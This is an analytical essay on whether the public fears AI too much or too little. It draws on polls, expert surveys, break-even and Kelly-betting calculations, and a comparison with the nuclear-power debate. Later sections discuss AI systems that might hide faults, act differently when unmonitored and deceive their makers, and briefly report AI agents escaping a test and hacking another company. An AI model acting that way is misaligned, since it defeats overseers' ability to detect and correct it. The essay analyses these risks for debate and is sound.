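UnHerd immediately objected to Sunstein's February column, asking how he could call people's fear exaggerated if nobody could specify the size of the threat. Allen Farrington made the same point at length in Merion West, arguing that not knowing that a threat is grave is very different from knowing that it isn't.

Sunstein could answer that he meant each person's risk at that moment, which was low for most Americans. But he also predicted that fear would exceed the actual risk as the disease spread. That prediction required an estimate of how far it would spread, which he couldn't get from the electric shock experiments he cited. Many Americans may have been neglecting probability in February, but their fear could still have matched the risk by chance.

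A government deciding what to do that month needed a different calculation, one that compared the cost of acting early with the harm it could expect to prevent. The $8 trillion from Greenstone and Nigam can serve as a rough measure of the harm from an uncontrolled epidemic. If early testing and isolation would have cost $80 billion and prevented a quarter of that harm, the programme would have broken even at a 80/(0.25 × 8,000), or 4 percent, chance of the virus spreading widely. An official who thought that chance was 10 percent should have paid for the programme, even while telling people, correctly, that it probably wouldn't be needed.

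People who think the public is too calm can make the same mistake. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records six speakers who blamed complacency or denial for delaying work on AI safety and two who said fiction had taught people to fear a robot takeover. Both groups may be right about some of the public, but someone who wants to override public opinion on AI still needs an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Sunstein's March column was more persuasive than his February one because it compared deaths with costs and didn't rely on diagnosing anyone's biases.

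## What the public and the experts fear about AI

People who think the public fears AI too little have to compare the public's views with those of experts, because they can't point to a death toll, as people eventually could with COVID-19. They also need to say whether they mean that the public believes in the risk too little, worries about it too little or gives it too low a priority.

### What the specialists complain about

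In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that people underestimate the risk of extinction, which is a mistaken belief. The physicist Max Tegmark made a broader complaint in April 2023 in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, a Time article that takes its title from a film about people who ignore an approaching comet. He wrote that the most influential responses to the danger from AI had been denial, mockery and resignation. Denial is also a mistaken belief, but someone who is resigned may believe the warnings and give up anyway.

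The next month, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a poll in which 61 percent believed AI could threaten civilisation and more than two-thirds worried about its negative effects. If Tegmark meant the general public, most of it was not in denial. He may have meant politicians and technology companies, whose responses have more influence.

Other warnings have been about how much priority AI risks should get. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argued that society's response was inadequate given how fast AI was expected to progress. Neither text claims that ordinary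 people think AI is safe.

The most precise version of the complaint about the public comes from a pollster, not an AI-risk specialist. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of those voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and still did not name AI among their top two issues.

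By those figures, about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. So roughly 7 percent of the people who expected extinction ranked AI that high, hardly more than the 6 percent of all voters who did. Rounding makes the exact number uncertain, but thinking that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had little effect on how people ranked it. It would still be too strong to say that these people don't care, because an issue can matter a great deal to someone and come third.

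### How likely people think extinction is

Pollsters also asked Americans about extinction in two polls from the autumn. The research firm Public First ran one online for Politico, as reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos ran the other, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table lists both with the two polls above.

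| Poll | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Americans | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| The same poll | | A significant risk or almost certain | 37% |
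| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9 to 13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |

Most Americans agree that AI *could* destroy humanity or that the risk is at least moderate, but only about a third call the risk high, and fewer call extinction likely. The answer options also affect the result. In the Politico poll, another 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent saw none, according to the Russian-language 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. "Moderate" was therefore the middle of five answers, and people with no firm opinion may have chosen it for that reason, though they would still count towards the 63 percent.

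None of these polls collected probability estimates, which the break-even formula requires. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably call that a high risk, as could someone who puts it at 60 percent.

Asking for a number causes another problem, because the answer can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked college graduates for the chance that humanity would go extinct from any cause by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when people gave a percentage. Others answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events, and their median was about 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second, and the break-even probability for almost any precaution against extinction would fall between them.

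Some respondents may have been expressing dislike of AI rather than estimating its risk, which would help explain why so few of the voters who say they expect extinction treat it as urgent. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* took the Politico result as a sign of strong negative feeling about AI and warned against using the majority's view to judge the real risk.

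In the ABC poll, extinction was also the risk that the fewest people rated high. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it.

People don't seem to dismiss the warnings, though. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that about half of the Americans in the Politico poll thought AI executives believed their own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Only 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

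### How worried people are

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the longest record of public worry about AI. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In its survey of 22 to 28 June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned, 37 percent felt both equally and 9 percent were more excited. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since.

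Other polls find more worry because they don't ask people to weigh it against excitement. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI (Texas Scorecard, 2026). *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that 73 percent were worried in June about the increased use of AI, up from 68 percent in 2023. Someone who is both very worried and very excited counts as worried in these polls but not among Pew's 52 percent.

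Much of this worry is about jobs rather than catastrophe. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A truck driver in Minnesota brought up *The Terminator* when he spoke to AP, but said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

In September some polls asked about worries closer to the specialists'. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 73 percent worried that AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm to society.

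These polls came at a frightening time, but many people already thought AI was moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about two-thirds of 5,119 adults held this view in February. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, and in September a researcher publicly left Anthropic because he feared AI could wipe out humanity. When AP and the research organisation NORC asked a similar question in the autumn, the figure was 64 percent.

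The wording of the question affects the answers even more when pollsters ask what to do about AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be bad. Given a choice in the Politico poll, 48 percent preferred to pause development and 31 percent to continue it. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Yet when Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73 percent said developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of other countries.

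When YouGov asked Americans about the end of humanity without naming AI, 41 percent were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause it. The phrase could include nuclear weapons, so some of the fear in polls about AI may be a more general fear of technology.

Films and unfamiliarity don't explain the worry about AI very convincingly. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and only about one in ten named robots or science fiction. A film may still shape someone's fears without being the first thing they mention. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people but expect more harm from it. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of people aged 40 and over.

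Americans worry more about AI than people in most other countries Pew has studied. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was 50 percent in the United States, about the highest, and 16 percent in South Korea. The Politico poll of 12,407 adults in six countries found smaller differences between countries. 72news.ru reports figures of 51 percent in Britain, 50 percent in Canada, 48 percent in France and the United States, and 45 percent in Germany. The site says these people see a danger in uncontrolled AI, but the American figure matches the share who wanted a pause, so the other figures probably measure support for a pause too.

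Anyone who claims that "the public" fears AI too little needs to say which country and which group of experts they mean. By the same standard, South Koreans could be too calm and Americans too worried.

### How high people rank AI as an issue

The complaint has the most support when it is about priority. Before the November elections, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important 16 issues were to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, with 44 percent calling it very important, compared with 84 percent for the economy, 73 percent for the future of democracy, and 41 percent for environment and climate policy. More Democratic voters (54 percent) than Republican voters (34 percent) called AI very important.

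Pew let people call any number of issues very important. When pollsters make people choose, few pick AI. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal. He said AI was the bottom option in a post-election poll, with 1 percent naming it as what drove their vote. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents to the poll put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

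Exit polls asked about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

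| Question | Share |
|---|---|
| Data centres were a crucial or major factor in the vote (NBC exit poll) | 56% |
| AI is very important to the vote (Pew) | 44% |
| AI is one of the two most important issues (The Argument) | 6% |
| AI is what drove the vote (Cygnal) | 1% |

The data centre figures are poor evidence of how much priority people give to preventing an AI catastrophe. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey that asked 1,000 adults why they opposed the centres. The answers included harm to the environment (28 percent), a worse quality of life nearby (15 percent), a broad distrust of AI or its industry (13 percent) and higher bills (10 percent). Someone can vote against a data centre to protect the town's water without having extinction in mind. The buildings may also give people with vaguer worries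 something specific to oppose. Mills counts 41 local contests, and voters opposed data centres in 40 of them.

AI can rank low among voting issues even when people fear it, because its rank depends partly on what else is happening. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that in the AP Voter Poll, about 4 in 10 voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, which left about 3 in 10 for everything else. People could have become more worried about AI during the year and still ranked it lower if they had also become more worried about petrol prices.

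The low priority voters give AI may also partly reflect what the parties offered. In the ABC poll, 49 percent trusted neither party to handle AI. A voter who is terrified of AI but thinks both candidates would do equally little about it has to choose between them on other grounds, and would look the same as a calm voter in an exit poll.

### Which experts to compare the public with

Pew reported in April 2025 that AI experts were much less worried about AI than the public was. It had surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. It drew the experts from people in the United States who had spoken at AI conferences or written papers for them.

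| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Expect AI to benefit the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Expect fewer jobs because of AI over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 58% | 56% |

Americans fear AI too much by these experts' standard. But the two groups had almost the same view of regulation, so the experts' optimism doesn't seem to come from a belief that AI needs no rules.

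Many AI researchers also think extinction is possible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. The respondents were 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 percent of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

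Other researchers answered a narrower question, about the chance that humans would cause such an outcome by failing to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, even though losing control of AI is only one way the broader outcome could happen. Question wording, which makes polls of the public hard to interpret, evidently affects AI researchers' answers too.

The researchers saw a 5 percent chance of extinction, but they also expected large benefits, which may help explain the excitement. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Experts can therefore believe something frightening without worrying much about it, just as many voters can without treating it as a priority.

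People who specialise in risks from AI give higher estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Straits Times. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's research institute, surveyed 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what people intended. That outcome includes more than extinction, and those who replied may have been unusually worried.

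Forecasters are the least alarmed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 *superforecasters*, people who had predicted political and economic events unusually well in earlier contests, debate 80 experts on various catastrophic risks for months, with prizes for good forecasts and arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

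The questions in these surveys covered different outcomes and periods, but that can't explain most of the gap between 0.38 percent and 30 percent. Each group is also an imperfect standard for judging the public. Specialists in AI risk may have chosen their field because they were already worried. AI researchers are often paid to build the technology, and the toxicologists who worked for industry show why that matters. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few months or years, and nobody knows whether that skill extends to predicting extinction.

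People who know how to build AI also don't always know the arguments about how it might go wrong. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to do things like gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

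One explanation is that researchers become worried when they learn the arguments. Another is that worried researchers look for the arguments, while others hear a little, find it unconvincing and read no further. Field's survey can't distinguish these explanations. Even so, a researcher's lack of worry is weak evidence against a risk if the researcher has never encountered the main argument for it.

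The forecasters' record on AI is another reason to trust the lowest estimate of extinction risk less than the superforecasters' reputation would suggest. During the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more so. This doesn't show that either group was wrong about extinction, since a more capable AI isn't necessarily deadly.

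It is hard to test with these numbers Wiener's prediction that experts would rate unprecedented catastrophes as more likely than the public does. The 27 percent of voters who call extinction likely are far more pessimistic than the median AI researcher, but the 22 percent who told Politico that the risk was very small or absent may be more optimistic. The median American in the Politico poll called the risk "moderate", which could mean more or less than 5 percent.

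### Which way an override would go

The public may still be wrong to rank AI low, but how wrong depends on whose estimate one uses. About 340 million people live in the United States. If the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is right, the expected number of American deaths from AI by 2100 is 1.3 million, or about 17,000 a year. That is less than half the number who die on American roads, and hardly anyone treats road deaths as a voting issue. The 3 percent that AI experts gave in the same tournament implies about 130,000 deaths a year, roughly three times the road toll.

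People who work on existential risk would object that this leaves out the generations who would never be born. Including them would make *H* in the break-even formula vastly larger and could justify a high priority even at 0.38 percent. But including them is a judgment about how bad extinction would be, and voters who disagree may still be right about the probability.

The specialists also do not always need to overrule the public. More than four times as many Americans think slowing AI down would be good as think it would be bad, so a law to slow it down would defy President Trump, who wants fast development, but not most of the public. Yudkowsky's call in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest training runs goes further than the proposals in most of these polls. But even that may not override the public, since people could keep using existing AI systems during the halt, and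 a plurality told Politico that they wanted a pause.

A government that worried only as much as the AI researchers in Pew's survey would often have to override the public as too fearful. It would think AI less likely to reduce the number of jobs than most people do, and it would be more willing to let the technology spread. Anyone who wants governments to follow the experts on AI, and means the people who build it, is therefore asking governments to set aside a good deal of public fear.

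Those researchers' estimates of extinction could still justify strict rules. Suppose a very expensive safety law would halve the risk of extinction, at a cost that people consider 1 percent as bad as extinction. The law would be worth its cost if the probability of extinction were above 0.01/0.5, or 2 percent. The median AI researcher's 5 percent would justify the law, and so would the specialists' higher estimates, but the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would not. If most of the public wanted the law, following the superforecasters would mean overriding people for being too afraid, which nuclear engineers have often wanted governments to do.

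## The charge of a double standard and the answers to it

Many people who want stricter rules for AI also think that governments were wrong to give in to fear of nuclear power. Critics suspect a double standard. Like those who now warn about AI, opponents of reactors were sure of themselves and predicted catastrophe. They also argued that nuclear power was unlike any other technology because its waste would stay dangerous for thousands of years and its fuel could end up in bombs. If their warnings did more harm than the reactors, critics can fairly ask why anyone should trust similar warnings about AI.

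The best-known version of this comparison is in *Should GPT exist?*, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in February 2023. He wrote that anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s "felt absolutely sure" they were doing the right thing. He argued that they made reactors slow and expensive to build, which forced countries to burn more fossil fuel and so helped cause climate change. Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at the time.

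His history is a little too simple. His only evidence that the activists had no doubts is that he has never read of any, and the argument that fear caused deaths is much stronger for countries that closed working reactors than for those that never built any. But people can certainly be confident, well-meaning and wrong about a frightening technology.

Aaronson added that if warming from fossil fuels turned out to prevent another ice age, the activists would have saved civilisation after all. Because such consequences are hard to foresee, he declines to endorse anyone's detailed forecast about AI, whether utopian or apocalyptic. This uncertainty doesn't favour building AI quickly, because someone who can't predict the outcome can't rule out a disaster. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent.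 He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured continuing with "extreme caution".

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) made a broader accusation, that some of the alarm about AI is a *technopanic*, an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They accept that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics are level-headed. But they list signs of panic: religious language about godlike machines and the end times, references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and failure to mention the drawbacks of those controls. They also argue that fear benefits both campaigners and companies, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful.

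Most of these signs would accompany a true warning too. Anyone who correctly foresaw human extinction would talk about the end of the world and want sweeping controls. The exception is silence about costs, which is a fault in any argument. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, whom they quote, wrote that "panic is necessary" because people can't otherwise respond to a threat to the whole species, but the anti-nuclear campaigners could have used the same excuse. The profit motive may explain some of what chief executives say, but not why a researcher would leave a well-paid job at Anthropic to warn people about AI.

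### AI critics who support nuclear power

Some of the people most worried about AI do hold both views. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that one of the main influences on his childhood was a book he read at nine by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle. He remembered it as a reply to people who were scared of nuclear power and wanted to regulate it "into oblivion". He grew up thinking of scientists and engineers as the good side and of their opponents as the heirs of those who had resisted smallpox vaccination and steam engines.

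As an adult he still thought that regulators had usually been too cautious. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful medicines and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful ones. A reader pointed out that the estimate leaves out the worthless medicines that nobody tries to sell because regulators would reject them.

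Yudkowsky began to change his mind in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. He noticed that it might wipe out all intelligent life on Earth, and concluded that his attachment to the benefits had kept him from seeing this earlier. Even then, he wanted to develop AI as fast as possible so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, and only later saw this as a mistake. His fear of AI therefore didn't grow out of a general dislike of technology, though that doesn't mean the fear is correct.

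Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the book's website, they write that they publicly champion nuclear energy and support medical trials that deliberately infect informed volunteers. They even approve of London having burned so much coal during industrialisation because, although it gave many people lung cancer, it raised everyone's standard of living.

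Someone can hold both views without applying a double standard, because a single rule can support both if it applies the same way whether the public fears a risk too much or too little. But Yudkowsky and Soares call AI "a very unusual case", so they need to justify the exception with reasons they would also have accepted from an opponent of nuclear power.

### A gamble with everyone's life

Yudkowsky and Soares give scope as the reason, distinguishing gambling with your own life from gambling with the lives of your customers, of bystanders, or of the whole human species.

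The break-even formula can justify both building reactors and restricting AI, because it takes account of scope, as the size of the harm, *H*. If avoiding one death is worth $5 million, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $40 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. A precaution that cost $1 trillion and halved the risk would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 20,000. If the worst possible reactor accident would kill 100,000 people, somewhat more than Greenpeace's estimate for Chernobyl, *H* is $500 billion, and the same precaution wouldn't be worth its cost even if the accident were certain.

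But an opponent of nuclear power could have made the same argument. Reactors can help a country make nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war might kill nearly everyone. When readers raised other ways to end the world, Yudkowsky replied that nuclear weapons had not struck him as a probable cause of total extinction. That may be right, but it is a claim about probability, not scope, and scope alone can't settle the matter because almost any new technology has some tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the odds of winning the gamble on AI are "awful", but that claim needs its own evidence.

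Another problem with describing AI as a gamble is that doing without it is risky too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building AI that far surpasses humans to surgery for an otherwise fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such an AI might cure most of what kills them. Critics say opponents of nuclear power made a similar omission by counting the deaths from reactors but not those from coal.

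In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

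This model leaves out future generations, as Bostrom says, and including them would make extinction much worse. It also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for centuries, which most people would find monstrous. Finally, it compares building superintelligence now with never building it, although a government could also build it later.

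In Bostrom's later models, waiting several years is often best when the initial risk is substantial. A rough version of the calculation starts from the 62 million people who die each year, about 0.8 percent of the population. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Reducing the risk from 10 percent to 8 percent would easily justify the year. Bostrom thinks the best plan may be to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But on Bostrom's assumptions, a year's delay for safety research that achieved nothing would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths, so people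 who want a delay should be able to say what they expect it to accomplish.

### Betting everything on a coin

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power but treats AI differently. In his reply, *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), he explained why, using a method that helps gamblers and investors decide how much to stake on a favourable bet.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1,000 and can bet any amount on one coin flip a day, double or nothing. The gambler guesses right 75 percent of the time, so each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average. After five days, a gambler who stakes everything each time will have about $7,600 on average, while one who stakes $1 a day will average $1,002.50. But the gambler who stakes everything has to win all five flips to have any money left, and the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent. After 50 flips,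 the chance is about 1 in 1.8 million.

*Kelly betting* avoids this by maximising the long-run rate of growth. If the gambler stakes a share *f* of their money, a win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*. The growth rate depends on the average logarithm of these multipliers:

0.75 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.25 ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when

0.75/(1 + *f*) = 0.25/(1 − *f*)

which gives *f* = 0.5. A gambler who stakes half their money each day can expect it to grow by about 14 percent per flip in the long run, with no risk of losing everything.

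Alexander thinks that science and technology are excellent bets. Some technologies, such as leaded petrol and thalidomide, have gone badly, but society mostly recovered, and the gains from the others were far larger. A technology that could destroy the world is different because society could not recover if it went badly. He imagines a world that tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. A few people die in accidents, and the rest live in safety and abundance. If the world instead tries ten technologies like AI at the same odds, it survives only if all ten go well, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

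That alarming number comes mostly from the even odds. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that Alexander had more or less assumed his conclusion. The table repeats the calculation with other odds, some from estimates of AI extinction risk.

| Chance that each technology ends humanity | Chance of surviving one | Chance of surviving ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Alexander's example) | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% |
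| 5% (median AI researcher) | 95% | 60% |
| 2% (Aaronson) | 98% | 82% |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 99.6% | 96% |

The number of times people take the risk also matters. If the danger comes from a single transition to superhuman AI, the middle column applies. If every more powerful model brings a new danger, the right-hand column is a closer fit, and even a small risk from each model adds up.

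The Kelly formula can't set a limit on acceptable risk either. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if extinction counts as losing everything, any chance of it outweighs any possible benefit. Taken literally, the formula would rule out vaccination. Alexander imagines that the first person to try a vaccine took a 0.000000001 percent chance of creating a germ that killed everybody. That is 1 in 100 billion, or less than a tenth of one expected death in a population of 8 billion. It would also rule out doing nothing, since an asteroid might hit the Earth. If every option has a value of minus infinity, the formula can't rank them.

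Alexander doesn't take Kelly betting literally. He writes that it would be "pretty depressing" if nobody ever tried to create AI, and he accepts that people should sometimes run a risk of destroying the world. But then he has to say how much risk is too much, and he can't get that limit from Kelly betting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests, very tentatively, that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

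The argument works better as advice about how much to bet. Testing a model before release, limiting who can use it and keeping the ability to switch it off are ways to bet less than everything. A containment building around a reactor core serves a similar purpose. The advice is useful even to someone who thinks Alexander's odds are far too pessimistic, provided that the precautions work.

A reader also objected that refusing to build AI, like building it, stakes humanity's whole future on one choice. That would be true of a permanent ban. A temporary one leaves people free to build AI later, whereas nobody can reverse extinction.

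### Failures that hide themselves

Alexander also argues that faults in AI could be unusually hard to notice. When an aeroplane crashes or a reactor melts down, engineers find out that something is wrong. A faulty AI system might pretend to work, wait until it could do the most damage, and spread to millions of computers before anyone noticed. He doesn't think the good record of other technologies should reassure anyone about this. If Osama bin Laden had opened a laboratory to make a supervirus, he argues, past exaggeration of the dangers of science would have been no reason to leave him alone.

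If Alexander is right, a good safety record is much weaker evidence of safety for AI than for reactors. A reactor with a 1 in 100 chance of an accident each year would have less than a 1 percent chance of running for 500 years without one, so 500 years without an accident would be strong evidence that it was safer than that. But an AI system that behaved well only until it could get away with behaving badly would, up to that point, have the same record as a safe one.

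But almost no evidence could count against this argument. Misbehavior by an AI system counts as evidence of danger, while good behavior may mean the system is hiding something. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title led them to expect. They run an AI company, so they have a reason to want the book to be wrong, but people who predict a catastrophe still need to say what would make them less worried.

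Technologies other than AI can also do hidden harm. Lead and asbestos did, and opponents of nuclear power could point to cancers that nobody can trace to a reactor. But a technology that actively conceals its faults from the people inspecting it would be new.

In a comment on Aaronson's second post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubted that AI systems could deceive their makers well. He pointed out that they did nothing perfectly, and that even image classifiers still made embarrassing mistakes after more than a decade of progress. A system that tried to deceive its makers should also slip up sometimes. If so, researchers would probably catch weaker systems misbehaving before a stronger one could hide it.

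That prediction makes the argument about hidden failures easier to test, because researchers can check whether AI systems behave differently when nothing indicates that they are being monitored, and whether more capable systems conceal this better. Specialists should worry less if researchers repeatedly find no such behaviour using methods that caught it when it was deliberately trained into a system. Someone whom no such result would reassure is like an opponent of nuclear power whom no safety record could satisfy.

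### Why worry lasts longest about risks that are hard to study

Reactors have a long operating record, which eventually corrected both the engineers and the public. Nobody has a comparable record for superhuman AI.

In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel explained why this could distort people's priorities. When someone first hears a plausible argument that something might end civilisation, it may be reasonable to give a 10 percent chance that it is a major risk. There is then a 90 percent chance that a thorough investigation would be reassuring. But some risks are much easier to investigate than others. Climate scientists can use tested models and records of past temperature changes, while people who study AI risk have had to rely much more on analogies and ambiguous concepts such as "intelligence" and "objectives".

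He illustrates this with two slot machines. Each has a 10 percent chance of being a type that always pays out, and otherwise never pays. The first has a model number, so a gambler can call the manufacturer and will probably learn that it is worthless. The second has no markings, so the gambler still gives it a 10 percent chance. The gambler ends up more hopeful about the second machine only because it is harder to study.

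In the same way, specialists may worry more about AI than about climate change partly because nobody can investigate the risk from AI properly. Garfinkel doesn't think this makes them irrational. The gambler is right to choose the unmarked machine over one that almost certainly never pays, and people are right to worry more about a danger they can't rule out than about one they mostly can. But they should expect to look too worried in hindsight. Garfinkel's example is overpopulation, which many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s thought might soon destroy civilisation.

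The result also depends heavily on the 10 percent. One reader replied that about 99 percent of the ideas that made him think "maybe" would turn out to be implausible. If he gave those a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and treated the other 1 percent of ideas as certain to cause it, his starting estimate would be

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1

or just under 2 percent. A safety law that broke even at 2 percent would be well worth having on Garfinkel's figure and narrowly fail on this one, and nothing in the history of AI can show which figure is right.

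By Garfinkel's argument, the early opponents of nuclear power were also more reasonable than Aaronson allows. By early 1979 American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years without a major accident. When an event hasn't happened yet, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at three divided by the period of observation. Here that is 3/500, or about 1 in 170 per reactor per year. At that rate, a hundred reactors would have had an accident every 20 months on average. The record alone couldn't yet show that reactors were safe, and the engineers' calculations turned out to be too optimistic. It was reasonable to be worried in 1979, but it was a mistake to remain just as worried after thousands more reactor-years with far fewer deaths than people had feared.

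This suggests a fairer version of the charge against AI-risk specialists. The opponents of nuclear power went wrong by staying equally alarmed whatever happened, not by being alarmed early, when there was little evidence. The specialists would repeat that mistake if their own alarm stayed the same whatever happened next.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

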